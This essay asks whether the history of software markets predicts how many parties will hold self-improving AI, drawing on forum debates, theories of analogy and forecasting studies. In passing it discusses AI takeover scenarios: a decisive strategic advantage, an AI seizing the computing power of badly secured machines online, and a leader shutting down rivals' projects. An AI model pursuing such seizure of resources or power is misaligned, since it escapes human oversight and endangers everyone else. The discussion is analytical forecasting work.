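# Does the history of software markets predict who will hold self-improving AI?

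## The claim that the first self-improving AI wins, and the reply from software history

Forecasters disagree about the distribution of advanced AI, meaning how many parties will hold systems near the best available and how far the leader will be ahead of the rest. Some expect one laboratory or government to get so far ahead that nobody else matters. Others expect several firms to sell systems of about the same quality, as several firms now sell cars.

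People who expect many parties to hold self-improving AI often argue from the history of software. Google was not the first search engine and Windows was not the first operating system, so being first to build a self-improving AI may not determine who holds the technology either. Their opponents answer that we can learn nothing about a machine that improves itself from search engines and operating systems.

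Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. For example, a system might program like an ordinary engineer in spring and by winter write software that no engineer could have written. Recursive self-improvement is an AI system doing the research that produces a better AI system, which then does the same. For example, a model might find a better training method, and a successor trained by that method might find a better one still. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) called the result by its common name, an "intelligence explosion", and listed writers from I. J. Good in 1965 to David Chalmers in 2010 who expected programs able to replace people in almost every field, including AI research, to speed up technology greatly by designing their successors.

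A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. For a new restaurant, it might be every restaurant that opened in the same town over the last ten years. Someone taking the outside view forecasts from the record of that class. If half of those restaurants closed within three years, they would give the new one a 50% chance of doing the same. Someone taking the inside view forecasts from how the particular case works, which here means the cook, the rent and the street. In a 2008 blog debate, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over which view suits AI. The book version has chapters called "The Weak Inside View" and "Abstraction, Not Analogy".

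### A critical mass of self-improvement

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which by 2011 was working on the risks of advanced AI. In an interview that year with the mathematical physicist John Baez, he guessed that the first AI over "some critical threshold of self-improvement" would win everything. He compared it to the first pile of uranium to have a neutron multiplication factor greater than 1.

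That factor is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if the factor is below 1 and grows without outside help if it is above 1, so a small difference can decide the outcome. Starting from a million neutrons, a factor of 0.98 leaves about 40 after 500 generations, while a factor of 1.02 produces about 20 billion. The counterpart in AI would be the number of further improvements that each improvement enables the system to find. Progress depends on human engineers supplying new ideas until that number passes 1, after which the system's own work is enough to sustain the growth.

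The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction gives a reason to expect sudden growth but doesn't, on its own, suggest that only one party will have it. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942. A Soviet group did the same four years later, and nothing in the physics of the American pile prevented it. The first self-improving AI would take everything only if it grew very fast compared with the lag (the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level), or if whoever controlled it used the head start to stop the follower.

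Yudkowsky did mention another threshold that fits the latter case. An AI might be the first one clever enough to seize the computing power of every badly secured machine online, which would take computers away from everyone else as well as help it grow. He thought there were several such thresholds, and that whoever crossed any of them first might gain a critical advantage. He also wanted careful developers to keep as much of a lead as they could, because a reckless team has an easier job if it skips the work of getting the system's values right.

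He called all this a guess, and others doubted it from early on. *How far can AI jump*, an essay written after a conference of the Singularity Institute, divided the institute's worry into two claims: that any AI above human level will improve until it takes over the world from all other entities, and that it will have the wrong values when it does. The essay described both as unlikely. The history of software bears only on the first. *What if AI doesn’t quite go FOOM?* ("foom" is forum slang for a very fast takeoff) suggested that hardware might be a limit, because if chips stop getting cheaper, the computing power that a self-improving AI needs could stay unaffordable for generations. Yudkowsky himself, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quoted a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found a "notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. So when the argument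 from software was first made against the winner-take-all claim, neither side had a worked-out account of how a lead would grow.

### The exchange of September 2010

Both arguments appear in a comment thread on LessWrong, a forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. One commenter quoted a passage arguing that whoever is first takes everything. The commenter said it needed a sequel pointing out that Google wasn't the first search engine, Windows wasn't the first operating system, and being first helps but isn't everything.

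A critic immediately objected that this was the wrong time to use the outside view, because the reasoning in the quoted passage obviously did not apply to search engines. Nobody had ever argued that a search engine would take the whole market because it was first past some threshold, so the failure of early search engines could not count against the passage's argument.

The defender of the analogy replied that computer software seemed an appropriate reference class for other computer software, and offered a rough mechanism in which an immature technology can lose its place to another that matures faster. The critic responded with a jab about what superficial similarities do to people's brains. The defender reasonably objected that the critic clearly disliked the analogy but hadn't made clear why. The exchange also covered two early attempts at machine intelligence. Eurisko, a program of the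 early 1980s, could revise its own rules of thumb, and Deep Blue, an IBM machine, beat the world chess champion in 1997. Neither kept a lead, so being first did not seem decisive in machine intelligence either.

These cases are closer in subject than Windows, but they don't test Yudkowsky's claim either. His claim is about the first system to pass a threshold, and neither Eurisko nor Deep Blue passed one. They were pioneers, meaning they were first or early in a product category. An AI firm could enter the field thirty years late, overtake every pioneer, and still be the first to pass the threshold.

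The critic then compared self-improving AI to a car built entirely out of radioactive metals and plastic explosives. Farsighted people who have studied the design conclude that after a short run at full speed, the explosives will ignite, drive the metal together and set off a nuclear explosion. It would be silly to add, for balance, that the Model T Ford dominated its era without levelling a city and that Ferraris go very fast without exploding. The critic held that a self-improving AI has more in common with that car than with Windows or Deep Blue, because it has a part that could take control of the future, which a desktop operating system lacks.

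The parable is right that if a new case contains a mechanism that every member of the reference class lacks, the good record of the class is no evidence that the mechanism is harmless. But the parable also assumes that its farsighted people have analysed the car correctly, which readers accept because they know enough about fission. In the case of AI, the correctness of the analysis is in dispute. Anyone can exempt a favourite forecast from history by claiming that the new case contains a special mechanism, and history is one of the few checks on people who do this. A critic who rejects the historical comparison therefore has to say what the mechanism is and why it would work.

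The defender recognized this objection but complained that it boiled down to saying that machine intelligence could differ from existing programs in some large but unspecified way. The defender also argued that if Google developed machine intelligence first, the analogy would be "an exact isomorphism". This argument is weak, because the company's name was never what caused one search engine to overtake another, and a firm that overtook its rivals in one market could be impossible to overtake in the next. The defender's other argument is better. It was that even if everything happens faster now, so that a young leader spends less time exposed to challengers, innovation has sped up as well, so the challengers get correspondingly more chances in that time. The defender therefore expected a first-mover advantage (the benefit of being early, apart from the quality of the product) about as big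 as elsewhere in the computer industry, large but "not necessarily decisive".

The argument about speed works when the acceleration reaches everyone, as it eventually does with faster computers and better programming languages. But when one laboratory's system improves itself, it speeds up only that laboratory's work until something leaks or is copied.

The critic's next point, the best in the thread, was that recursive self-improvement differs from continued improvement by the same people outside the product. Microsoft's engineers wrote each new version of Windows, and they could leave for a competitor. A rival who wanted to match Microsoft's pace of improvement needed good programmers and could hire them. If the product improves itself, the leader owns the best improver, and a rival cannot hire it away.

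The defender disputed only when the difference would arrive. Full automation of programming would come long after partial automation, which had to some extent already arrived in compilers, refactoring tools, code generators and automated tests. People would want to review code for quite a while, so humans might stay involved for a long time. The defender expected that fairly sophisticated machine intelligence would exist and the interesting race would take place before the last human left the process, with no one party gradually pulling ahead. Even in a world of machines, teams of them might compete, perhaps with antitrust bodies to preserve the competition.

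By this stage both people had moved from the reference class to inside-view questions about how programming gets automated, step by step, and whether a firm that has automated nine tenths of its research already pulls away from one that has automated eight tenths. The slow withdrawal of humans also supports the defender's case less clearly than the defender supposed. It makes an abrupt jump less likely, but a firm whose tools do most of its programming may gain an advantage over its rivals well before humans stop reviewing the work, if it keeps the tools to itself. Ordinary compilers never had this effect because everyone could get one.

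### The same argument in 2013

The argument came up again on the same forum three years later. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a post about the danger of states racing each other to build AI, mentioned in passing that whoever builds the first AI can take over the world. A commenter asked for a citation, pointing out that the first AI was built decades ago and had evidently not taken over the world. The post's author replied that "AI" in the post meant artificial general intelligence, which excluded programs such as chess engines. As with Eurisko, the confusion was over whether "first" meant the first AI of any kind or the first to pass a capability threshold.

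The commenter then added that the first operating system, the first search engine and the first government didn't take over the world either, and that pioneers have mostly lost to bigger rivals that overtook them. Someone complained that this was "reference class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison class that suits it and nobody looks at the object itself. The commenter replied that tennis needs someone to hit the ball back, and that analogy is a basic tool of thought.

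Somebody countered the software comparison with another reference class, pointing out that the first hominid species with human-level intelligence did take over the world. The original commenter replied that humans have not taken over in many senses, since other creatures, and even the microbes in our own bodies, outnumber and outweigh us. The microbes in a human body in fact weigh only a few hundred grams, but numbers and weight are beside the point, because whether gorillas survive depends on decisions people make. A better reply would have been that this is a single case, and that it is not even certain which species came first. If Neanderthals had minds like ours, as some archaeologists think, then at least two species reached human-level intelligence and lived side by side for thousands of years before only one was left.

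The reply that mentioned hominids also argued from the properties of AI itself. If research becomes secret and one team reaches human-level AI, another team is unlikely to reach superhuman AI first. If research is public, many teams could stay close even past the human level. Still, a human-level program can run very fast, so it could probably improve itself enough to keep its lead. The commenter doubted that research would become secret, because economic pressure would push firms to embed machine intelligence in products, and again held that faster progress would benefit all players alike.

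Others in the thread thought history a poor guide because the arrival of AI would be a singular event, comparable perhaps only to the origin of life. One participant objected that if the event is without precedent, nobody can claim to know the risk either, because there is nothing to measure it by. This objection applies to anyone who dismisses every past case and then quotes a confident probability, but not to someone who argues from a mechanism and admits to being unsure of it.

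### Does the first entrant win, does the market concentrate, does the winner gain power outside it?

Both threads run together these three questions, and the software cases do not give the same answer to each.

Google and Windows both entered their markets after competitors, which suggests that the first entrant does not reliably win. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the first company to sell an AI product has already won. It is a poor reply to Yudkowsky, who thinks the advantage goes to whoever first crosses the threshold of self-improvement, regardless of when they entered the market. Testing his claim against software history would mean looking for a point after which a leading product, whoever made it, could no longer be caught.

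The same two examples suggest that the market may still end up concentrated. People remember Google and Windows because each came to hold most of its market. Anyone who fears that a single party will control advanced AI will find little comfort in hearing that it will be the tenth entrant rather than the first. The defender in the 2010 thread hoped for antitrust bodies. *The Second Superintelligence*, an essay on what might follow the first such system, predicted that antitrust regulators would take a particular interest in superintelligence because it would be the most valuable possible application of information technology. But it also noted that intelligent programs typically sit on servers, where competitors find them hard to copy and regulators find them hard to inspect, so trade secrets protect them better than patents would. This weakens the hope, in the 2013 thread, that putting machine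 intelligence into products would make it common property, since millions of people can use a program on a server without learning how it works.

The software cases are least useful for predicting whether the winner gains power outside the market. Microsoft at its height could set prices and squeeze rival software makers, but it could not close their offices by force. The winner-take-all claim is about power on that scale, a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. In a passage from the book *Singularity Rising*, which its author posted under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, the first nation with an obedient "ultra-AI" immediately gains the capacity to terminate its rivals' AI projects. The post itself supposed that the US military would confiscate a private project before then, in which case the firm that won the market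 would not end up with the power.

A market lead would turn into that kind of power only if self-improvement gives a very large head start and whoever has that head start, human or machine, wants to prevent competitors and acts on it. No search engine ever had to meet these conditions. If either condition fails, several powerful systems can exist together. The commenter's remark about governments illustrates the difference between the first system taking over and many systems doing so. The first government did not take over the world, but about two hundred governments now hold nearly all of its land.

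## What separates a structural analogy from a superficial one

The critic in the 2010 exchange called the likeness between self-improving AI and other software superficial, and the defender reasonably asked what was wrong with it. An analogy is structural if the new case shares the causes of the old case's outcome, and superficial if it shares only features that did not cause that outcome. Suppose a restaurant with a green door closed because its landlord doubled the rent. Another restaurant's green door would be no reason to expect it to close, but having the same landlord might be.

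This is easy with restaurants because everyone knows roughly why they close. People disagree much more about why one software firm overtakes another, and nobody has yet watched an AI improve itself without human help. Three general accounts of analogy can help assess the argument that AI is software, so it will be held like software. "Held like software" here means that a leading firm can still lose its lead to a rival.

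### Shared features and shared causes

The simplest way to judge an analogy is to count similarities. AI and ordinary programs have many. Both consist of code, run on computers that anyone can rent, cost little to copy, and come from firms that compete for the same programmers. John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable.

Many resemblances are irrelevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a deliberately absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and if every resemblance counted as support, this would be evidence that congruent line segments do too.

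In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a better method, writing the old case and the new one side by side in two columns. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table for someone wondering whether humans live on the moon. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the Earth and the moon both being spherical. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the Earth having an atmosphere and the moon having none. The presence of humans belongs to the neutral analogy, because the person knows that the Earth has them but not whether the moon does. The argument from software markets to AI can be laid out the same way.

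| Ordinary software | Self-improving AI | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Consists of code that costs little to copy | Consists of code that costs little to copy | Positive |
| Human programmers improve the product | The product improves itself | Negative |
| Rivals can find out how the leader's product works | Unknown | Neutral |
| A firm in front can lose its lead | Unknown | Neutral, and the point in dispute |

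Hesse listed the features of each case in a column. She called the similarities and differences between the cases horizontal relations, and the connections between features of a single case, usually cause and effect, vertical relations. She required an analogy to have some observable similarities between the cases, causal relations in the old case that might also hold in the new one, and no known difference in anything essential to those causes.

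"AI is software" easily meets the first requirement. It doesn't yet meet the second, since no firm ever lost its lead just because its product was made of code. A defender of the analogy has to supply the cause. One possible cause is that rivals can hire people who know how the leader's product works, build something as good, and deliver it to every user within months because copies cost so little. This explanation depends on the people as well as the code, which makes the third requirement harder to meet. If followers caught up by hiring the sort of people who had improved the leader's product, a product that improves itself differs from ordinary software in an essential way.

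A single causal difference can outweigh any number of similarities. Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, quotes Hesse's remark that an argument is weak or invalid if the known differences "tend causally to prevent" the conclusion. For example, the moon has no air to breathe, so its similarities to the Earth, however many, are poor evidence that it supports life.

Her demand for causes may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour, its crooked path and its sulphurous smell. Sharp points attracted laboratory electricity, so he guessed that they would attract lightning too. He was right, though he knew of no causal link between the twelve shared properties and the attraction to points. But Franklin ended his list by asking for an experiment to test his guess, and a forecaster can't run an experiment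 in advance to test a guess about who will hold self-improving AI.

Meeting the demand also doesn't guarantee a true conclusion. As Norton points out, nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound and water waves need a medium to travel through. They reasonably inferred that light needs one too, but they were wrong. A defender of the software analogy could likewise get the history of software right and still be wrong about AI.

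### Relations and attributes

The psychologist Dedre Gentner studied how people work out what an analogy means. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983) distinguished attributes, which belong to one thing (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planets revolve around the sun). Someone who hears that an atom is like the solar system concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

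People also prefer some relations to others. The sun is both hotter and more massive than the planets, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Gentner argued that this is because mass belongs to a connected system with distance, attraction and revolution, where a change in one changes the others, and heat does not. She called this preference for connected relations the systematicity principle. When two things share attributes but no relations, as a sunflower and the sun do, she called the likeness a "mere appearance match" and thought it could explain very little.

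"Consists of code" is an attribute, so "AI is software", with nothing added, is close to a mere-appearance match. A relational version would be that engineers leave the leader for a rival and improve the rival's product, which shrinks the leader's advantage. This is a much better argument, but it has little to do with software. It could be equally true of firms that make jet engines, so a forecaster who accepts the argument should study those firms too.

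The defender in 2010 would probably have answered that AI is software, not merely similar to it. Gentner's term for this is literal similarity, in which two cases share most of their attributes as well as their relations. She observed informally that learners notice literal similarities first but get little causal understanding from them, because the cases share too much to tell which part matters. A search engine and a language model both run in data centres, answer typed questions and are built by people with the same degrees. If one firm overtook another in search, any of these could look like the reason. Close resemblance also makes a case easier to recall. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports experiments in which surface features largely determined which past cases people recalled, though other researchers later disputed this.

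Gentner's theory explains how people interpret an analogy, and she treated whether to believe the result as a separate question. A closer match of relations isn't necessarily better evidence, though some later writers treated it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a counterexample. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more closely than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was probably warmer. But cold hinders life, so the analogy gives more reason to expect life on ancient Mars, even though the match is less complete.

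Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI with a uranium pile. The comparison maps a whole system of relations. Improvements correspond to neutrons, and both the AI and the pile have a multiplication factor with a threshold at 1. By Gentner's standard, this is a far better analogy than the comparison with Windows. But the correspondence doesn't show that the factor for AI ever passes 1, or that it stays above 1 once the system has used up the easy improvements.

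### Stating the link and looking for it in the new case

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, built on Hesse's columns but starts from the vertical relations. He requires a prior association, meaning a clear connection in the old case between the shared features and the outcome. He also requires potential for generalization, meaning some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference between the cases that would prevent it.

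Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Bartha tests this guess by taking the proof for rectangles, writing down every assumption in it, and checking whether any of them is known to fail in three dimensions. Listing the ways in which rectangles resemble boxes would not help.

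Historical analogies can't be proved, but they can still be tested by listing the causes of the historical pattern and checking whether each applies to the new case. A defender of the software analogy might argue that software leaders lose their lead because rivals can study their products, hire their staff and win over their users, and because the leading product doesn't speed up its maker's research. The last cause is absent for self-improving AI by definition. Whether the others apply depends on how much laboratories publish, how freely their staff move and how easily their customers switch.

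This narrows the dispute without settling it. It matters a great deal that the leader's AI made a discovery if rivals take years to copy it, but it may hardly matter if they copy it within weeks, because everyone soon has the benefit. The 2010 critic and defender could have argued about copying speeds instead of about whether Windows is like an AI.

Bartha's conditions are fairly easy to meet. By Norton's account, potential for generalization requires only that there be "no compelling reason" against carrying the connection over. This low standard suits a modest conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes two meanings of "plausible" when applied to a conclusion, that it deserves to be taken seriously or that it has a certain probability. Google was not the first search engine, and that is enough to make the overtaking of an AI leader worth taking seriously, but not to establish whether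 the chance is 20% or 80%. The 2010 defender used the phrase "not necessarily decisive" to claim only that the conclusion deserved to be taken seriously, but readers on both sides tend to take it as a claim about probability.

Norton doubts that any general conditions can sort good analogies from bad. He thinks a particular fact supports each successful one. Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing sunlight, and concluded that the moon has mountains. His conclusion was justified because light travels in straight lines and tall things catch it first, on the moon as on the Earth. The comparison with mountains on the Earth was a convenient way to express this reasoning. Galileo also found depressions on the moon that looked like seas, but they contain no water.

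On Norton's view, anyone who knew how fast methods leak from one AI laboratory to another would not need the examples of Windows or Google. Bartha objects that this approach gives little guidance when the underlying fact is uncertain, and that is the situation with self-improving AI. But Norton's point still changes how to use the history, because past cases can show which facts about AI to investigate even where they can't reliably predict the result.

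### Every case belongs to many classes

A forecaster who takes the outside view, counting how often leaders lost their lead without examining the causes, must still decide which leaders belong in the sample. As Hájek (2007) explains in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, we can classify one event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification.

John Venn described this problem in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that nine out of ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine out of ten people with consumption benefit from it. These statistics could both be true, but a doctor couldn't tell from them whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to Madeira.

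If Google built the first self-improving AI, a prediction of whether it would still lead five years later would depend on the precedent chosen. Google has closed many of its products, including the social network Google+. But its search engine and browser both came to lead their markets after others had entered first, as others have in AI. Governments might treat the system as a weapon, in which case the atomic bomb is a precedent, and the United States was the only country to have the bomb for four years. The system might also count as a new kind of intelligent creature, and humans, the last such creature to appear, still have no equal.

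The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be Englishmen with consumption, if there were statistics on them. When two classes conflict and nobody has data on their overlap, Reichenbach thought no conclusion follows until someone collects the data. Here the overlap is self-improving AIs built by Google, and none exist. To get any statistics, the forecaster has to drop either "Google" or "self-improving", and that choice largely decides the forecast.

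Calling the forecast a personal degree of belief doesn't avoid the reference class problem either. Hájek argues that the problem arises in some form for several interpretations of probability, including the subjective one, and not just the frequency one. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* offers a partial remedy for people who make many predictions at once, such as a bank scoring a million borrowers. But it concedes that statistical tools can't solve the problem for an individual case, and a takeoff would probably happen only once.

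So choosing a reference class involves judging which features matter. Anyone who groups self-improving AI with software products assumes that whatever decided who led in software will also decide who leads in AI.

### Where the categories come from

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to justify such a judgement. According to the summary in a rerun of Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" (19 November 2008), he held that people who call an argument an analogy often miss its point. To predict anything, we ignore most of what we know about it and keep what is relevant. An abstraction is a category that does this, and it succeeds if it captures the important details.

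Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, partly because he was astonished that Hanson had compared self-improving AI with the work of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. He agreed that everybody uses categories, but he wanted to know where each one came from. Categories based on observed similarities differ from those based on an understood cause. For example, one can predict that Socrates will die after drinking hemlock because other people have died of it. One can also predict it without having seen anyone drink hemlock, by knowing that a chemical in it blocks the signals between nerves and muscles.

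Yudkowsky also discussed Hanson's example of how burdensome a hammer is to carry in a tool kit. Hanson had mentioned its volume and mass. Yudkowsky pointed out that shape matters too, since a thin pin ten feet long would be a great nuisance despite its small volume. Everyone agrees at once because they can imagine trying to fit the pin into the kit. Yudkowsky concluded that people choose their categories by thinking about causes, even when they then present the forecast as an outside view. In his opinion, calling human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI all "singularities" assumed most of Hanson's conclusion before the argument began.

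Hanson replied in the comments that the distinctive feature of Yudkowsky's scenario was a sudden increase in growth, caused by stronger feedback from the system's knowledge to its further growth. He said economists already had categories for this, "vetted over decades by thousands of researchers" who had tried them on other systems. He wanted categories that had proved useful elsewhere, and he later invited Yudkowsky to look at the track record of people who had used "intelligence" and "self-improving" in the same way. Another commenter noted that if Hanson's "singularity" was broad, Yudkowsky's "optimization process" was too.

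Hanson's standard guards well against categories invented to reach a favourite conclusion, but a category that works for one question can be useless for another. In Hanson's history of growth, as Yudkowsky later set it out, the number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, the number of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next stage that doubles every week or two. Even if this is correct, it is only a forecast of how fast the total grows, and a world economy that doubles every week could belong to one firm or to thousands.

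Yudkowsky's alternative of reasoning from causes has a weakness too, because it gives much less assurance about AI than about poison. Biochemists can trust their account of hemlock because they have tested the same chemistry in thousands of other cases, but nobody has tested an account of recursive self-improvement that way. Yudkowsky partly allowed for this by saying that such reasoning could support only weak and vague predictions. Predictions like that can't confidently answer a question as specific as whether a single party wins everything.

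### Reference class tennis

When neither side can show that its category is the right one, the argument turns into what Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis" in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). His example was the expected intelligence explosion. A forum user had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of farming and industry, which suggests that the whole economy speeds up. Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of design by humans, which suggests that old patterns stop holding. Whoever turned out to be right could say afterwards that the event had resembled their class all along, but a class that people can confirm only after the event doesn't help them forecast it.

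He later gave three distinguishing marks of the game:

1. Many classes are available, and each person has a different favourite.
2. The new case differs from all the past cases more than they differ from one another, if they form a natural group at all and nobody picked them for their outcome.
3. The person who cites the class uses it to close the discussion, on the ground that things always happen that way.

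Only the second mark bears on whether the past cases are informative. The first is hardly an accusation, because Venn's problem makes it fit every case, including John Smith's. The third is a complaint about manners, and somebody can be rude and still have chosen the right class. Hanson also protested that he had never tried to stop anyone from arguing.

Yudkowsky explained the second mark with students who predict when they will finish their homework. If a student has several times planned to finish ten days early and each time finished one day early, the next assignment will probably go the same way, because it is similar to the earlier ones. Windows and Google's search engine differ in price, purpose and source of income, so software products are quite a mixed group, but people wrote and improved both of them. On the feature that the 2010 critic cared about, self-improving AI differs more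 from either product than they differ from each other. An AI system that helps its makers with a tenth of their research is much closer to those products, so a company's early AI systems could belong to the same group while its later ones do not.

Yudkowsky preferred to discuss how a particular system would work rather than argue over which class of past cases it belonged to. A commenter replied that this also puts the system in a class, that of things people understand best by examining the details and ignoring how similar things turned out. Yudkowsky answered that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour.

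The commenter had a point. Refusing every reference class assumes that detailed reasoning works on this kind of problem, and such reasoning has its own track record, which can be good or bad. But this doesn't support any particular class. If detailed reasoning about AI is unreliable, we should be more uncertain, but that doesn't make Windows a better precedent. The commenter also observed that the second and third marks of reference class tennis build a mistake into the definition, so nobody who used past cases sensibly could count as playing. Accusing someone of it therefore requires first showing that the past cases are too different, which makes the label unnecessary.

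### Five questions for every case

None of these writers drew up a test for whether the history of one technology is a guide to who will hold another. The test below is new and applies Hesse's and Bartha's demand for a stated cause. It consists of five questions, answered for each past product and for self-improving AI. A past case is evidence about AI if its answers match those for AI, or if any differences had little to do with the outcome. The choice of questions is a judgement about causes, so a reader who thinks something else decides who leads, such as government favour, could add a sixth.

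1. What does the improving? The answer may be hired engineers, data from users, outside contributors or the product itself. Rivals can hire engineers, but to get a product that improves itself they would have to buy access to it, copy it or steal it.

2. Do further gains get cheaper or dearer? Suppose a follower starts a year after the leader, works equally hard and copies nothing. If the first improvement takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader finishes its fifth improvement before the follower finishes its first. If each takes twice as long as the one before, the leader finishes its third in month 84 and the follower in month 96, and they are then level for seven years. The head start is the same year in both cases.

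3. How fast can rivals catch up? This is the lag, and it depends largely on spillover, meaning a rival's gain from the leader's work through publication, copying, hiring or theft. A lag of a year is short if products change once in a decade and very long if they change every week, so the lag has to be compared with the answer to the second question.

4. What holds users to the leader? There may be a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others use it, as a telephone does. Users may also have files that open in only one program, or simply never change the default. Such ties can keep a firm in front after its product has stopped being the best. They matter less if the leader can use its AI to do research and doesn't need customers to pay for it.

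5. Does leadership give power outside the market? The power in question is a decisive strategic advantage. If the leaders in past cases never had that kind of power, then the survival of their rivals is no evidence about what happens when a leader does have it.

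## How well forecasts by analogy do, and how much the choice of class matters

Answering five questions about every past case takes much longer than naming Windows and Google. Evidence can partly settle whether careful comparison improves a forecast, and researchers have tested forecasts by analogy on strikes, takeovers, investments and films.

The usual argument for consulting past cases is a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once helped design a course in decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each team member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member who had seen many such projects how those had gone. The man recalled that about 40% of the teams had given up and none of the rest had finished in less than seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Kahneman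 and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid choices and bold forecasts* that people tend to treat their own problem as unique and forecast from their plans, which makes them too optimistic.

The colleague already knew how teams much like his own had done at much the same job, but he didn't use that record when he made his guess. Forecasters of an AI takeoff have no comparable record to consult, because no takeoff has happened.

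### Three experiments

People use past cases without prompting, though not always relevant ones. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

He then gave 42 political science students an invented international crisis and asked what their country should do. Some versions had details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars, and others had details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees fleeing in small boats. The reminders of the Second World War made students favour stronger intervention, though how the refugees fled has no bearing on whether intervention works.

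The studies asked small samples of people to judge invented cases, so they can't show whether the reminders made anyone less accurate, but they do show that a superficial likeness can change a recommendation. This is a particular danger with self-improving AI, because forecasters have no close precedent to help them correct the mistake. A forecaster may think of search engines after reading about a "start-up" with a "product launch", and of the atomic bomb after reading about a "secret project" in a "desert compound", even if both descriptions are of the same laboratory.

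Memory is selective too. *The least likely of times* (2005) reports three experiments in which people asked to recall any instance of an event chose one as atypical as those chosen by people asked for an atypical one. They then used it to make extreme forecasts of their own feelings. The experiments didn't cover markets, but famous successes such as Google and Windows are likewise a poor sample of software businesses.

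Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tried a more disciplined method on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile bid for a telephone company, and a dispute between two countries over a dam. Experts listed as many similar past conflicts as they could, rated each from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matched its outcome to one of three to six possible outcomes of the conflict being forecast. The researchers then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one. For example, one expert compared the telephone bid with a bank takeover (8 out of 10), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3), so the forecast was the outcome matched to the bank takeover.

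Averaged across eight conflicts, each weighted equally, unaided experts were right 32% of the time (106 forecasts) and the structured method was right 46% of the time (97 forecasts). Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. The structured method did better than unaided experts in seven of the eight conflicts. In the dam dispute, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the experts. The exception was the nurses' dispute, where the experts were right 73% of the time and the structured method 57%.

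The researchers did not assign experts to the two methods at random, and only experts who could think of an analogy counted as having used the structured one. If those experts simply know more, their knowledge could explain some of the accuracy credited to the method. But the 2004 working paper shows that the 44 forecasts from experts who tried the method and couldn't think of an analogy were 34% accurate, slightly better than forecasts from experts who weren't asked for analogies. So experts who can't think of an analogy don't seem to be worse forecasters.

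Experts who could name two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who could name only one. Those who also had direct experience of the most similar case were right 60% of the time, though on only 23 forecasts. But Green and Armstrong found that people with five or more years in conflict management did slightly worse than the rest. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the expert's own analogies. Only 25% of those forecasts were right, compared with 45% for the mechanical rule on the same cases.

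This evidence supports comparing cases carefully and then sticking to the result. But strikes and takeovers happen every year, and the best forecasts came from people who had been through something similar. A forecaster can have direct experience of search engines or chip factories, but people disagree about whether those are similar to self-improving AI. Because the method relies on each expert's own similarity ratings, the 2010 defender's ratings would lead to a forecast that leaders lose their lead, and the critic's would lead to the opposite forecast.

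Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) tested larger sets of cases in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than relying on a few analogies the decision maker already knew. In a study of film revenues, what they called similarity-based forecasting did better than standard statistical regression.

Weighting by similarity counts every past case but gives similar ones more weight. Suppose a studio compares a new film with three old ones that earned $100 million, $40 million and $20 million, and rates their similarity 8, 4 and 2 out of 10. The plain average is $53 million. The weighted average is (8 × 100 + 4 × 40 + 2 × 20) / 14, or about $71 million. The head of a major studio told interviewers for McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* that he usually compared a new film with one past film and had never used more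 than two.

The same article describes a private-equity group whose members expected a median return of about 50% on a current investment. When they filled in a table of comparable investments, they saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. Such a gap shows that the two methods give different forecasts, but only the investment's actual return can show which was more accurate.

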